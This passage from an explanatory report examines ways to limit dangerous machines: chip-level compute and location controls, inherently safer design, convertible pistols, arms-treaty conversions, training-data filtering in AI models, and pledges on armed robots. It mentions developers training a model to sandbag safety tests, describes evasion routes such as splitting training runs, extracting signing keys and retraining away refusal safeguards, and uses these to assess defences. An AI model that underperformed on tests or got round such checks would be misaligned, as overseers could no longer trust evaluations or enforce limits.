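6. The company runs the safety test on the same chips, and the guarantee processors sign the result. If the model passes, training resumes.

By the 29th day, each chip has done only 10²¹ operations, one ten-thousandth of the limit. No single chip's count would show that the run had reached the limit, so the guarantee processors can enforce it only if they can identify which chips are working on the same model.

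Nvidia's signed driver left out its mining limit by mistake. If the update left out the rule in the same way, five groups of experts reading the published code would probably notice.

The safety test is the weakest part. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that developers could train a model to deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, and that preventing this is a very difficult open problem. If a developer did this, the hardware would let a dangerous model through even while enforcing the rule perfectly.

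### Finding a chip by the speed of light

A simpler rule would limit where a chip may operate. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers get around the restrictions. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators in December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

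Satellite positioning is a poor check because an owner can feed a receiver false signals. Delay-based location checking uses timing instead. A trusted server, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. If the round trip takes time t and the signal travels at speed v, the distance d to the chip can be no more than

d = vt/2.

Light travels about 300,000 km per second, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 300,000 × 0.010 / 2 = 1,500 km. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed, which lowers the limit to about 1,000 km if the whole route is fibre. The larger figure is safer to enforce because a cheat could send the signal part of the way by radio.

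Suppose the landmark is in Singapore and a buyer says his chips are in Malaysia. A reply within 10 milliseconds rules out mainland China and Hainan, which are more than 1,900 km from Singapore. A chip smuggled to Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would need at least 17 milliseconds to reply even if the signal travelled at the speed of light, and about 26 milliseconds through fibre.

Any added delay makes the chip seem farther away, so the smuggler cannot use delay to fake a location in Malaysia. But if a slow network stretches the reply from a chip that really is in Malaysia to 25 milliseconds, the limit on its distance is 3,750 km, and the test can't rule out Shenzhen. The rule should therefore require proof that a chip is near an approved place. If the rule only required the chip to appear far from Beijing, a smuggler could beat it by delaying the chip's reply.

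The test also assumes that the signing key has stayed inside the chip. Someone who extracts the key can copy it to a cheap computer in Singapore, which answers the landmark while the chip works in Shenzhen. The landmark then measures the distance to that computer instead of the chip. This is a realistic worry, since one of the 2025 memory-bus attacks extracted the keys that Intel's servers use to sign attestations.

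The check would be cheap to run. Ansari cites an estimate of less than $1 million over several years for a network of several dozen landmarks. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the check's accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to identify the country unless the chip is near a border.

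### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software lets them verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the US Commerce Department. Nvidia says it covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips.

The customer installs a small program on each server to send readings to a service that Nvidia runs. The program is open source and can only read data, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). It works on Nvidia's three latest generations of chips, but attestation works only on the newer two, Blackwell and Vera Rubin.

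It is less clear how the tool establishes a location. According to Nvidia's technical description, customers can view servers in groups enrolled at the same site. If the tool relied only on the location a customer entered at enrolment, it would be no more reliable than the settings file that listed a training light. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool also uses communication delays, but TecnoAndroid reports that Nvidia has not explained how it will check locations during audits. Nvidia has not given a start date for the requirement.

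A smuggler can remove the program or never install it. But once Nvidia requires it, a company whose chips stop reporting has to explain why, and the missing reports may be enough to justify sending an inspector.

Knowing a chip's location doesn't establish who is using it. A Chinese company can rent a chip in Malaysia over the internet without importing anything. To address this, Commerce Department rules that took effect on 19 November 2026 require a licence to send advanced AI chips to any data centre that serves countries barred from buying them, according to eTeknix's *NVIDIA Requires Cloud AI Providers to Reveal GPU Locations*. Malaysia and Singapore are a particular focus (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

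### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require checks on exported chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

The bill had not become law by early December 2026, but its chances were good. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last congressional leader whose approval the bill needed agreed on 3 December to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. The package also includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access by Chinese companies.

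The committee's text of the Chip Security Act is less strict than some descriptions suggest. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its definition of a "chip security mechanism", which can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, including periodic audits at the customer's site. The Commerce Department would choose among these and would have up to a year to impose the requirement. ZDNet Korea reports that the bill compels neither location tracking nor remote shut-off, and that the department could waive parts of it. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, which draws on a congressional press release, says instead that the bill mandates location verification.

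Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects to the word "periodic" because an owner who can predict an inspection can move the chips back in time for it. Rehman argues that inspections should instead be random or at very short notice. The criticism is sound, and the department could act on it without changing the bill.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia representatives privately told him that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Fleet Intelligence makes his account more believable,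 but it does not show that tracking would work if a chip's owner resisted it. Foster also plans a stricter bill that would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate, much as RAND proposed in 2024.

### How close the mechanisms are to use

Ansari rates each mechanism on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have working prototypes or products. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no fundamental research. Those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones have no clear route to being built. The table lists a selection of the mechanisms.

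| Mechanism | Rating in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing and usage records | Currently deployable |
| Physical inspection of data centres | Currently deployable |
| Delay-based location checks in software | Near-term |
| Location checks in tamper-resistant hardware | Requires R&D |
| Counting operations on the chip | Requires R&D |
| Signed claims from a flexHEG | Requires R&D |
| Off-switches built into the chip | Requires R&D |
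| Limits on data exchange between chips | Speculative |
| Approval of training runs by several parties | Speculative |

Ansari based the ratings on a review of published work and did not test any of the mechanisms. Still, the ratings are discouraging for anyone who wants a treaty soon. Most of the methods that are ready involve observing AI companies from outside or depend on the companies' cooperation. Methods that would constrain an unwilling owner do not exist yet.

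Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of a flexHEG is feasible, but they expect early versions to be less secure and to support simpler rules. Several hardware problems remain.

- The enclosure has to withstand attacks by governments. Ansari quotes an estimate that reaching a high standard of physical security could take several years. IBM's sealed card had trouble with heat, and an AI chip gives off far more of it.
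- Large training runs use thousands of chips. In 2025, the encryption and attestation built into AI chips did not yet support work spread over several of them, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would.
- Nobody has published figures on how much a guarantee processor would slow the chip by handling all its traffic.
- A single guarantee processor is easier to protect than thousands of blocks, but one successful attack on it removes every rule.
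- Every party has to be able to monitor the factories and supply chain for the enclosures and guarantee processors. Otherwise a government could suspect a rival of building a weakness into them.

Ansari argues that designers should aim for enclosures that reveal tampering with AI chips, rather than enclosures nobody can break. Nuclear inspectors already rely on seals that reveal tampering, which they visit to check. This approach would be much easier to build, but it only works in countries that let the inspectors in.

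### Is a remote control a security hole?

Nvidia says in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its chips have no built-in way to disable them remotely and should never have one. It argues that any hidden access becomes a weakness for hackers to find. It cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with a backdoor for the government. Researchers soon found serious flaws in it. Nvidia also points out that hospital scanners and air-traffic radar rely on its chips.

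This is a strong argument against a secret switch. It is much weaker against a location check, which only reports where a chip is, or against a published design that the buyer knows about. But publishing the design of a flexHEG would not protect the keys that authorise its updates. A thief who stole a single master key could stop every chip of that kind at once. This would be a class break that imposes a restriction instead of removing one. Requiring signatures from several governments would make the theft much harder.

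Nvidia prefers optional software that the user controls, which is sensible protection against hackers, but smugglers would have the same control and will opt out. Nvidia partly concedes this with its new requirement for neoclouds, although Fleet Intelligence is still software and Nvidia describes it as a means of verification.

Buyers may also stop trusting the chips. In the summer of 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking functions in its H20 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. Nvidia denied that they existed, but suspicion alone can damage trust in a closed design. An open design would let foreign buyers check for themselves, but those who remained suspicious could turn to other suppliers. As more of them did, a rule in American chips would achieve less. Ansari warns that the period in which a few companies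 dominate chipmaking is already ending.

### Who could shut the chips down

Whoever controlled the rules for the world's AI chips would have enormous power. Petrie and colleagues suggest sharing that power so that no government could change the rules alone. If an update needs signatures from k of n governments, any k of them can impose a rule, and any n − k + 1 can block one.

If chips stop working without a newly signed update every three months, any group that can block updates can also shut down every chip by refusing to sign. When three of five governments must sign, three would have to refuse. Requiring all five signatures would protect each government from rules it disliked, but it would also let any one of them shut down the other four's chips.

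One remedy would be to let chips keep running under the old rules when no update arrives, though a country could then avoid a new rule by delaying the update. Another would be to allow some uses permanently, which Petrie and colleagues include in their list of possible basic rules as "irrevocably allowed workloads". A hospital's image analysis, for instance, could then continue whatever the governments decided. However, Ansari considers remote shut-off politically speculative because many states would refuse to give anyone that kind of leverage over them.

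### Chips already sold

A mechanism built into new chips does not restrict chips that have already been made. CNAS estimates that a programme begun today would take five and a half to eight years to reach enough chips.

Supporters can reply that old chips matter less each year. If the world's total AI computing power doubled every year, today's chips would provide only a sixteenth of it in four years. The reply is fair for rules about the largest training runs, which need many of the newest chips. Location software can also cover some chips already in use. But the old chips will be just as capable in four years, so people will still be able to do anything dangerous with them that they can do today.

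### Splitting the work into permitted pieces

An owner can also stay within the rules by dividing the work. Suppose the company with 10,000 chips presents its training run as ten unrelated projects with 1,000 chips each. After 29 days, each project has used 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the limit, so no guarantee processor detects a violation.

Limiting the data that chips can exchange would make it harder to combine the projects. RAND's fixed set worked this way, and a related proposal would have limited traffic outside an approved group to less than 1 gigabyte a second. But start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights on machines on different continents, connected at ordinary internet speeds. These models are much smaller than the leading ones, so the limit might still slow the largest training runs.

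Developers can also spread the work over time. Ansari lists loopholes in rules that count training operations, including adding a little training to an existing model, using a large model's answers to train a smaller one, and using more computation for each answer after training. A flexHEG could close some of these loopholes by attaching a signed history to every set of weights, so the count would continue when a model moved to other chips. Weights trained on ordinary chips would have no history. The guarantee processors could refuse to run them, but that would also shut out everyone who uses freely published models for harmless work.

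Programs that classify computing jobs might detect some of the splitting. Ansari reports that they recognised AI training with 95% accuracy in tests with cooperative users. Nobody has systematically tested them against users who disguise their work, and they are less accurate when the work is spread over several cloud companies.

These limits don't apply to small systems. The training robot's aiming program needs so little computing that it could run on an ordinary chip that no such rule would cover. Petrie and colleagues do suggest putting flexHEGs in military drones to verify the drones' programmed limits, but they add that it would be very difficult to prevent anyone from swapping the chip during a war.

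## Leaving the dangerous capability out

Swapping the chip in a military drone removes its programmed limits, but the drone can still fly and carry a weapon. The same problem affects any safeguard that a maker adds to a machine already capable of harm. Makers can instead build the machine without the dangerous ability, so that removing a safeguard cannot unlock it.

The training robot's designers could leave out its trigger motor and have the controller switch on the training light through a wire. If someone then put a real gun on the mount, the robot would aim it at the recruit but could not fire it, even if the settings file were wrong and the rule against shooting people were missing.

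Somebody could still build a trigger mechanism and get the controller to operate it, but this would take some skill, equipment and time, whereas swapping the guns took very little of each. The best measure of how well a designer has left an ability out is how much skill, equipment and time it takes to put it back.

### "What you don't have, can't leak"

Engineers developed this approach most fully in the chemical industry. In 1974, a cloud of vapour exploded at a plant in Flixborough, England. Many plants of that type held large amounts of hot, flammable liquid under pressure, because little of the raw material reacted on each pass and the rest had to go through the process again.

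In *Inherently Safer Plants*, Trevor Kletz recommends avoiding such a hazard instead of adding protective equipment, which was the usual response. A designer can use less of the dangerous material, keep it in a less dangerous form, replace it with a safer one, or do without the dangerous operation. He calls this inherently safer design, and its principle is that "what you don't have, can't leak". The toxic chemical that leaked at Bhopal, India, ten years after Flixborough was convenient but not necessary for companies to store. Many of them drastically reduced their stocks after the leak.

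In one of Kletz's examples, a control system adjusts the acidity of drinking water at a waterworks. If the waterworks uses sulphuric acid, a faulty command could add too much. With carbon dioxide, no command can overdose the water, because any excess does not dissolve.

In the notation used earlier, a software restriction keeps the harm f(c, h) below H only for commands in the permitted set C. Using carbon dioxide instead of acid keeps the harm below H for every command, so an attacker gains nothing by changing the list of permitted commands. This guarantee still depends on the hardware and would no longer hold if someone reconnected the acid tank.

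Kletz also distinguishes inherent safety from two kinds of added protection. A water spray is active, because someone or something has to turn it on. Fire insulation is passive because it needs no switching on, but it can fall off, or workers can remove it for maintenance and not put it back. A software restriction is active, since the program has to detect a danger and respond. The steel stop on the training robot's trigger motor is more like the insulation, because it works without the program but someone can unscrew it.

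### Where a software restriction ranks

*Hierarchy of Controls*, guidance from the US public health agency CDC, ranks five ways to protect workers, from most to least effective. The examples in the table apply this ranking to the training robot.

| Control | Example on the training robot |
|---|---|
| Elimination: remove the hazard | Train without a robot that aims at people |
| Substitution: use something safer | Replace the trigger motor with a wire to a training light |
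| Engineering controls: block the hazard | Fit a steel stop that only the mock gun's casing can push aside |
| Administrative controls: change how people work | Have a member of staff check the gun before each exercise |
| Personal protective equipment | Give the recruits body armour |

The CDC's guidance does not mention software, but a rule that blocks a command is probably an engineering control, because it works without anyone having to remember it. The CDC adds that the most effective engineering controls prevent users from modifying or interfering with them, and a software rule does not do this if the machine's owner can reprogram it. Software that only displays a warning, as DJI's drones now do near most American airports, ranks lower still because it depends on the pilot's decision.

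According to the CDC, elimination and substitution may be the simplest and cheapest controls while a machine is still being designed, but they can be very difficult to introduce into an existing process. A school that has already bought fifty robots with trigger motors would have to rebuild them all.

### The law on convertible mock guns

Some imitation guns can be made to fire, so British law has had to define how hard it should be to restore a missing ability. The *Firearms Act 1982* treats an imitation as a real firearm if it looks like one and is "readily convertible" into one, a term the Act defines by two conditions.

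1. A person can convert it without any special skill in building or adapting firearms.
2. The work needs only the tools that people commonly use for building and maintenance in their own homes.

Both conditions must hold. LCCSA's *R v William Bewley* (2012) summarises a 2012 case in which the Court of Appeal decided that a starting pistol was not a prohibited firearm, because converting it took special skill or uncommon tools.

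The test sets no time limit, so a conversion that took an amateur a month of evenings would count as much as one that took ten minutes. The second condition can also become easier to meet without any change to the gun if people come to own better tools.

*Commission Implementing Directive (EU) 2019/69* (2019) sets the European Union's test for alarm and signal weapons, devices that fire only blanks, irritants or signal flares. A device is exempt from firearms controls only if nobody can convert it with ordinary tools. The directive doesn't mention skill, so it appears to be stricter than the British test. A pistol that a trained gunsmith could convert with household tools, but an amateur could not, would pass in Britain and fail in the EU.

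The directive also requires that the essential components of an alarm weapon not fit or work in a real firearm, and that the barrel be impossible to remove without significantly damaging or destroying the device. The coded locks on nuclear weapons follow a similar principle. Member states must check that devices covered by the directive comply, and share their results on request.

### Britain's blank-firing pistols

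British adults can buy a top-venting blank firer without a licence unless it is readily convertible. The pistol fires only blanks, its barrel is fully blocked, and the gas escapes through the top. Sellers must also take care over its appearance, so at least half of the visible surface is a bright colour, but criminals paint the pistols black.

Police recovered more than 1,000 converted top-venting blank-firing pistols in criminal circumstances between 2021 and April 2025, according to NPCC's *Nearly 3,000 top-venting blank firers handed during national gun amnesty* (2025), a statement from Britain's police chiefs. Tests had shown that models from four Turkish manufacturers were readily convertible. The pistols were illegal under the 1982 test without any change in the law, though many owners had bought them believing they were legal. People in England and Wales handed in 2,962 pistols during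 a four-week amnesty in February 2025. Anyone who kept one faced up to ten years in prison.

Further tests found the same fault in five models from the Italian maker Bruni. Police had recovered about 70 converted Brunis since 2022, according to a Home Office letter reproduced in NARES's *Top Venting Blank Firing Firearms*. A second amnesty, in February 2026, brought in 1,374 guns, according to NPCC's *More than 1,300 firearms handed in during national amnesty* (2026). Only six were partly converted, and another 18 had modifications such as black paint. The police chiefs believed the vast majority of owners had bought their pistols for legitimate purposes.

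In 1992, a minister told Parliament that manufacturers and retailers normally submitted imitation guns for forensic assessment before selling them (Hansard (1992)), but convertible pistols still reached thousands of buyers. A written test therefore works only if somebody applies it to each model and tries to convert the gun as a determined criminal would.

The action seems to have helped. A 2024 police ballistics assessment expected converted blank firers to account for most future gun violence, according to NPCC's *Stopping imports of firearms through collaboration*. The National Crime Agency (2026) later reported that shootings with them were decreasing because fewer were available, and credited its own work and its partners'. The agency is judging its own success, but a fall in supply is a plausible cause. The agency also reported an increase in better-quality counterfeit firearms, though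 most criminals cannot get them. Some better-connected criminals may have turned to these because converted blank firers became harder to get.

The readily convertible test is based on what an amateur could do at home, so a criminal workshop with skilled staff may be able to convert a pistol that passes. British law covers some of that gap with a separate offence, *Possession of articles for use in connection with conversion*. It applies to anyone, other than a registered dealer, who has equipment that can convert an imitation firearm and intends to use it for that purpose, even if the conversion is difficult.

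### Bombers and submarines under New START

A state that designed and built a weapon has the skills and tools to restore it. New START, a treaty the United States and Russia signed in 2010, had to deal with this problem. It allowed each country 700 deployed long-range missiles and nuclear bombers, and a total of 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that the second limit was meant to stop either side from keeping a large reserve that it could quickly bring back into use.

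A country could reduce its total by destroying a launcher or bomber, or by converting it so it could no longer carry nuclear weapons. The United States converted some B-52H bombers to carry only conventional weapons. It also deactivated 56 launch tubes on its missile submarines, according to FAS's *New Data Shows Detail About Final Phase of US New START Treaty*.

Russia complained that it could not confirm the conversions were irreversible. A Russian letter from 2018 called the bomber changes "potentially readily reversible", according to Developments Today's *Post-Treaty Nuclear Posture Shift*. The analyst Pavel Podvig wrote in *New START controversies* (2018) that, as he understood it, the United States did not deny that the work on the submarine tubes was reversible. It still left the tubes out of its total, so it evidently thought the treaty allowed reversible conversions.

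Podvig disagreed. He thought that a tube that could still launch a missile should count as a non-deployed launcher, and that the United States should fill the tubes with concrete or do something similar if it wanted to exclude them. He was more forgiving about the bombers because he thought no bomber conversion was truly irreversible.

Filling a deactivated tube with concrete would waste almost nothing, because the tube has little other use. But a B-52 that cannot carry nuclear weapons can still carry conventional ones, and the only certain way to stop it from ever carrying nuclear weapons again is to scrap it. The United States wanted to keep the aircraft, so the most Russia could realistically hope for was a conversion that would take so long to reverse that inspectors would notice.

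That protection depends on inspections, or at least honest reports. In 2023, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty and stopped sending the required notifications, including those about conversions. The United States began withholding its own notifications that June, according to the US State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025). From then on, each side had to rely on its own intelligence to find out whether the other had reversed a conversion.

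The treaty expired in February 2026 with no successor. The US Air Force then said it was ready to restore nuclear capability to its whole B-52 fleet if ordered to, according to TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*. Of the 76 bombers, 30 could then carry only conventional weapons. If the United States restored these 30 and the 56 submarine tubes, it would add 86 launchers and bombers, more than a tenth of the old limit of 800. The Air Force's readiness supports Russia's claim that the bomber conversions were reversible, though it doesn't mean that anyone has given the order.

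### An AI model that never learned

Most safeguards in AI models resemble the bomber conversions because they leave the dangerous ability in place. A developer usually trains a model on a vast collection of text, which may include dangerous science, and then trains it to refuse dangerous requests. Someone with a copy of the weights can usually undo such safeguards within a few hundred steps of retraining, each of which adjusts the weights slightly.

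In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried leaving dangerous knowledge out from the start. They trained several models, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained one model on all of the text and the others on versions from which they had removed material related to biological threats. The full filter has two stages.

1. A program searches each document for terms on a blocklist, such as "pathogen". It keeps any document with fewer than two of them, which covers more than 90% of the collection.
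2. A small language model reads the remaining documents, estimates how likely each is to contain the unwanted knowledge, and discards those above a set threshold.

This filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. The researchers also tested a stricter version that skipped the second stage and discarded every document with at least two listed terms.

The researchers measured the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions on topics close to biological weapons but harmless in themselves. Random guessing should score 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second, harder version, the model never saw the options side by side.

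They compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model so that its internal processing of dangerous material becomes scrambled.

| Test | Filtered models | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Knew less than the unfiltered model | Knew less still |
| Options never shown together | About as good as guessing | Slightly better than guessing |
| Retraining on unrelated encyclopedia text | No knowledge regained | Protection quickly failed |
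| Retraining on papers about biological threats | Substantial resistance for 10,000 steps | Failed more than ten times sooner |
| Answer included in the text supplied with the question | Answered well | Resisted answering |
| Retraining and supplied text together | Failed | Failed |

The encyclopedia result matters for honest users as well as attackers, because a company that retrains a model on its own documents can accidentally destroy the model's safeguards, much as AECL did when it moved old routines to a machine without the old interlocks. The filtered models had no hidden dangerous capability that this retraining could restore.

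### The cost of teaching it back

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not a lot. Their retraining took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost about $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 per chip per hour. Anyone who can run 100 steps can probably afford several thousand more.

The researchers expect the data to be the bigger obstacle. The attack used a ready-made collection of 24,453 scientific documents, whose creators had spent over $200,000 on it and related datasets and tests. Someone who wanted to teach a model truly dangerous biology would need expert help to assemble the material. Nobody yet knows how much material would be enough.

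Most of this cost falls on the first attacker. Filtering raises F, the cost of the first success, but leaves c, the cost of each repetition, near zero. Once someone has retrained the model, they can publish the new weights, and others can restore the capability by downloading them, whereas someone who converts pistols has to modify each one separately.

Filtering also doesn't help if the missing knowledge comes from outside the model. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a research abstract containing the answer, the models could answer correctly. An AI agent with a search tool could find such an abstract itself. The researchers point out that a person could use the same search tool directly, so the model might add little. That is reassuring for single facts, but less so for tasks that require finding and combining hundreds of them, where a capable model could save a lot of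 work.

Combining the two methods helped because circuit breaking made the filtered models resist supplied text. Teaching a model false biology in place of real biology was no better than filtering alone and often raised the model's score on the test.

Filtering training data appears to work better for some abilities than for others. Other researchers have removed toxic text and found that models trained on the rest were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or obedience, which need no special knowledge. If they are right, a developer could use filtering to keep a model from learning the details of a dangerous experiment, but not to make it unwilling to help with one.

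The experiment is good evidence that missing knowledge is harder to restore than suppressed knowledge. It is weaker evidence about the most capable models, because the models in the study were small, handled only text, and performed worse than other open models of their size. A larger model might work out some of what its developer had removed, and a stronger attack might need fewer steps. Filtering one model also achieves little if an attacker can download an equally capable one that nobody has filtered.

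### What else goes missing

Removing a dual-use ability also removes its good uses. Actors use blank-firing pistols as props, and theatre companies and retailers handed in about 280 of the Brunis in the 2026 amnesty. ABTT's *Significant change to legislation around blank firearms* (2026), a notice for theatre technicians, states that the reclassified models no longer qualify for the exemption that lets theatres use some firearms. Owners received no compensation, because the government considered the pistols already illegal (Avon and Somerset Police, 2026). A theatre can buy a different prop, so the loss is small compared with the benefit of keeping convertible pistols away from criminals, who have killed people with them, though innocent owners bore most of that loss.

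The loss is harder to measure in an AI model. O'Brien and colleagues found no decline in abilities unrelated to the filtered material, such as common-sense reasoning and knowledge of law and history, but this doesn't show how much useful biology the models lost. In the last phase of training, the strict filter removed 9.36% of documents, while the version with a second stage removed 4.96%. The second stage therefore cleared about 47% of the documents that the blocklist caught, while the strict filter removed them all. Some of the topics in the test, such as the use of viruses to carry genes into cells, are also important in medicine, so a strictly filtered model might know too little to help a doctor working on gene therapy.

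Some machines cannot do their job without a dangerous ability. A refinery has to make petrol that burns, and a training robot has to be able to follow a running recruit. Designers can sometimes remove part of an ability, for example by giving a robot arm weaker motors, but a narrow edge can injure someone even at a force the standard permits. The training robot is an easier case because it needs to aim but does not need to pull a trigger. If designers remove the motor that could pull one, the school loses only the chance to practise with mock guns that have working triggers.

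O'Brien and colleagues suggest how a company that keeps a model's weights to itself could recover some of the good uses. The company could train the model without the dangerous knowledge and store that knowledge in a separate database, which the model could use only when working for trusted users. This would give the gene therapist useful answers without teaching them to the model that strangers use. The company would then have to decide whom to trust and keep everyone else out of the database.

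## Limits set by suppliers, contracts and law

Suppliers and courts can restrict harmful uses from outside the machine. A supplier can turn away a customer it does not trust or forbid a use by contract, and a court can punish someone who mounts a gun on a robot, even if the robot's software never detects the gun. But these controls work only on people whom a supplier or government can identify and pressure.

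### A pledge by six robot makers

In October 2022, Boston Dynamics and five other companies published *An Open Letter to the Robotics Industry and our Communities*. The five were Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree Robotics, according to Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022). A few people had publicised homemade armed versions of commercial robots, and the companies feared the public would stop trusting the machines.

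| What the companies promised | What the promise leaves open |
|---|---|
| Not to weaponise their general-purpose robots or the software they develop for them | Other people can still mount weapons |
| Not to support anyone else who does so | The letter sets no penalty for a company that breaks its word |
| To review customers' intended uses "when possible" | Resellers and later owners may have other plans |
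| To explore technical features that would reduce the risk | The letter names no feature and sets no date |

The companies added that they did not object to existing technologies that governments use for defence and law enforcement. They also admitted that their commitment was not enough and asked policymakers to prohibit misuse.

Boston Dynamics' terms of sale are stricter than the letter. According to a company statement on weaponisation, they forbid buyers to use its robots as weapons, to enable weapons, or to harm or intimidate any person or animal. The company can enforce these terms against a buyer, but someone who gets the robot second-hand may never have agreed to them.

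Resale had already caused trouble for Unitree, another of the signatories. In July 2022, a video showed one of its four-legged robots firing a weapon that a Russian hoverbike maker had reportedly fitted (Air Force Times, 2022). Russian media also showed a Unitree Go1 with a rocket launcher. Unitree replied that its products were only for civilian use, that it could not trace the robot's origin, and that resellers were to blame (South China Morning Post, *Chinese robotic dog maker Unitree distances itself from Russian report*). A maker that loses track of its robots once a reseller has them cannot review how the next buyer intends to use them.

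### Rifles on robot dogs

In May 2024, China's state broadcaster showed a robot dog firing an automatic rifle during military exercises with Cambodia. The robot weighed about 50 kg and could perform many tasks autonomously, according to Shane's (2024) *Chinese military's rifle-toting robot dogs raise concerns in Congress*, but in the video a remote operator controlled it as it walked and hopped (KSL's *China's military shows off rifle-toting robot dogs*).

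AOL's *Meet the Chinese army's latest weapon* describes a robot that looked like a consumer product with a rifle bolted on top and had Unitree's name clearly visible on its side. Unitree denied selling to the Chinese military, and it is unclear how the army got the robot.

One possible route is through universities. Kharon, a research firm, reports that nearly 30 Chinese institutions bought Unitree products over about five years, and that at least eight of the company's university customers hold licences for classified defence work. In December 2022, two months after Unitree promised to review its customers' plans, the North University of China stated that its Unitree purchase was for "weapon science and technology". If Unitree sold to the university directly, it could have learned the purpose from the purchase documents.

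Armed Unitree robots appeared again in a Chinese army video in April 2025 and in a college's military training exercise that July. According to ThreatBeat, the company stated in August that it "has always been a civilian robotics company" and that third parties had made all the military modifications. This may be true, because others can mount a rifle on a robot without its maker's help. Kharon reports that American Marines also armed a Unitree robot with a rocket launcher in late 2023.

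In June 2026, the Pentagon added Unitree to its list of Chinese military companies, which bars it from Defense Department contracts (Ticong, 2026, *Pentagon Blacklist Hits China AI Giants Alibaba, Baidu, and Unitree*). Beijing rejects the claim behind the list, according to Chan of the Associated Press. Unitree may lose some American business, but the listing does not disarm any robots the Chinese army already has.

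### The case for arming robots

Foundation, a San Francisco company launched in 2024, builds humanoid robots to carry weapons. In May 2026, it released footage of its Phantom robot carefully loading a mortar. The company says it has a $24 million Pentagon contract and has tested its robots in Ukraine, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Armed robots are on the horizon*. Its founder, Sankaet Pathak, took the company's name from Asimov's fiction. He emphasises the part of Asimov's first rule that forbids a robot to let people come to harm through inaction, and argues that armed robots will eventually protect people.

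Pathak starts from the fact that a pledge restrains only those who keep it. He says China and Russia do not share the view that nobody should arm robots, and the exercise in Cambodia supports his claim about China. If only one side holds back, the weapons still exist, and that side's soldiers have to face them. Armed robots might also deter attacks.

Supporters also expect robots to make fewer mistakes than soldiers. A frightened soldier may have seconds to decide whether a figure in a doorway is holding a rifle. A robot can wait for a better look, or even let the other person shoot first, because an army can replace it. American officials told the United Nations in 2026 that human judgement in war is often flawed even when it is lawful, and that AI can make force more precise. Supporters think robots should be judged against how real soldiers perform under fire, rather than against perfection.

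Militaries already accept automatic fire when people would be too slow to respond, as with ship-based guns that shoot down incoming missiles. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office that rewrote its policy on autonomous weapons, says the last point of human responsibility moves but never disappears, because a commander still decides to use force.

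This argument is serious, and it rightly makes the comparison with real soldiers. But an incoming missile is much easier to identify than an armed man in a street full of civilians. Even trained police officers have mistaken toys for guns. The hope for patience also conflicts with Pathak's plan to reduce human involvement when a robot has less than a minute to act. A robot that has to decide that quickly loses much of the advantage of being replaceable.

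Ryan Gariepy, who founded Clearpath Robotics, one of the companies behind the 2022 letter, thinks the technology is not ready. He says robots "fail in unexpected ways" and asks people whether they would let a robot manage all their email.

### Cutting off a remote service

A supplier has more control over a service than over a robot it has sold. An engineer known online as STS 3D built a motorised rifle mount that followed spoken commands, using OpenAI's Realtime API to interpret them. The API lets a developer's program communicate with one of the company's models. In a video, he told the system of an attack from the front left and front right, and the rifle swung round and fired what appeared to be blanks at the walls.

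In January 2025, OpenAI cut off the developer of a ChatGPT-powered robotic sentry rifle for violating its policies, which forbade using its services to develop or use weapons. The company told Tangermann (*OpenAI Cuts Off Engineer Who Created ChatGPT-Powered Robotic Sentry Rifle*) that it had "proactively identified" the violation and ordered the developer to stop.

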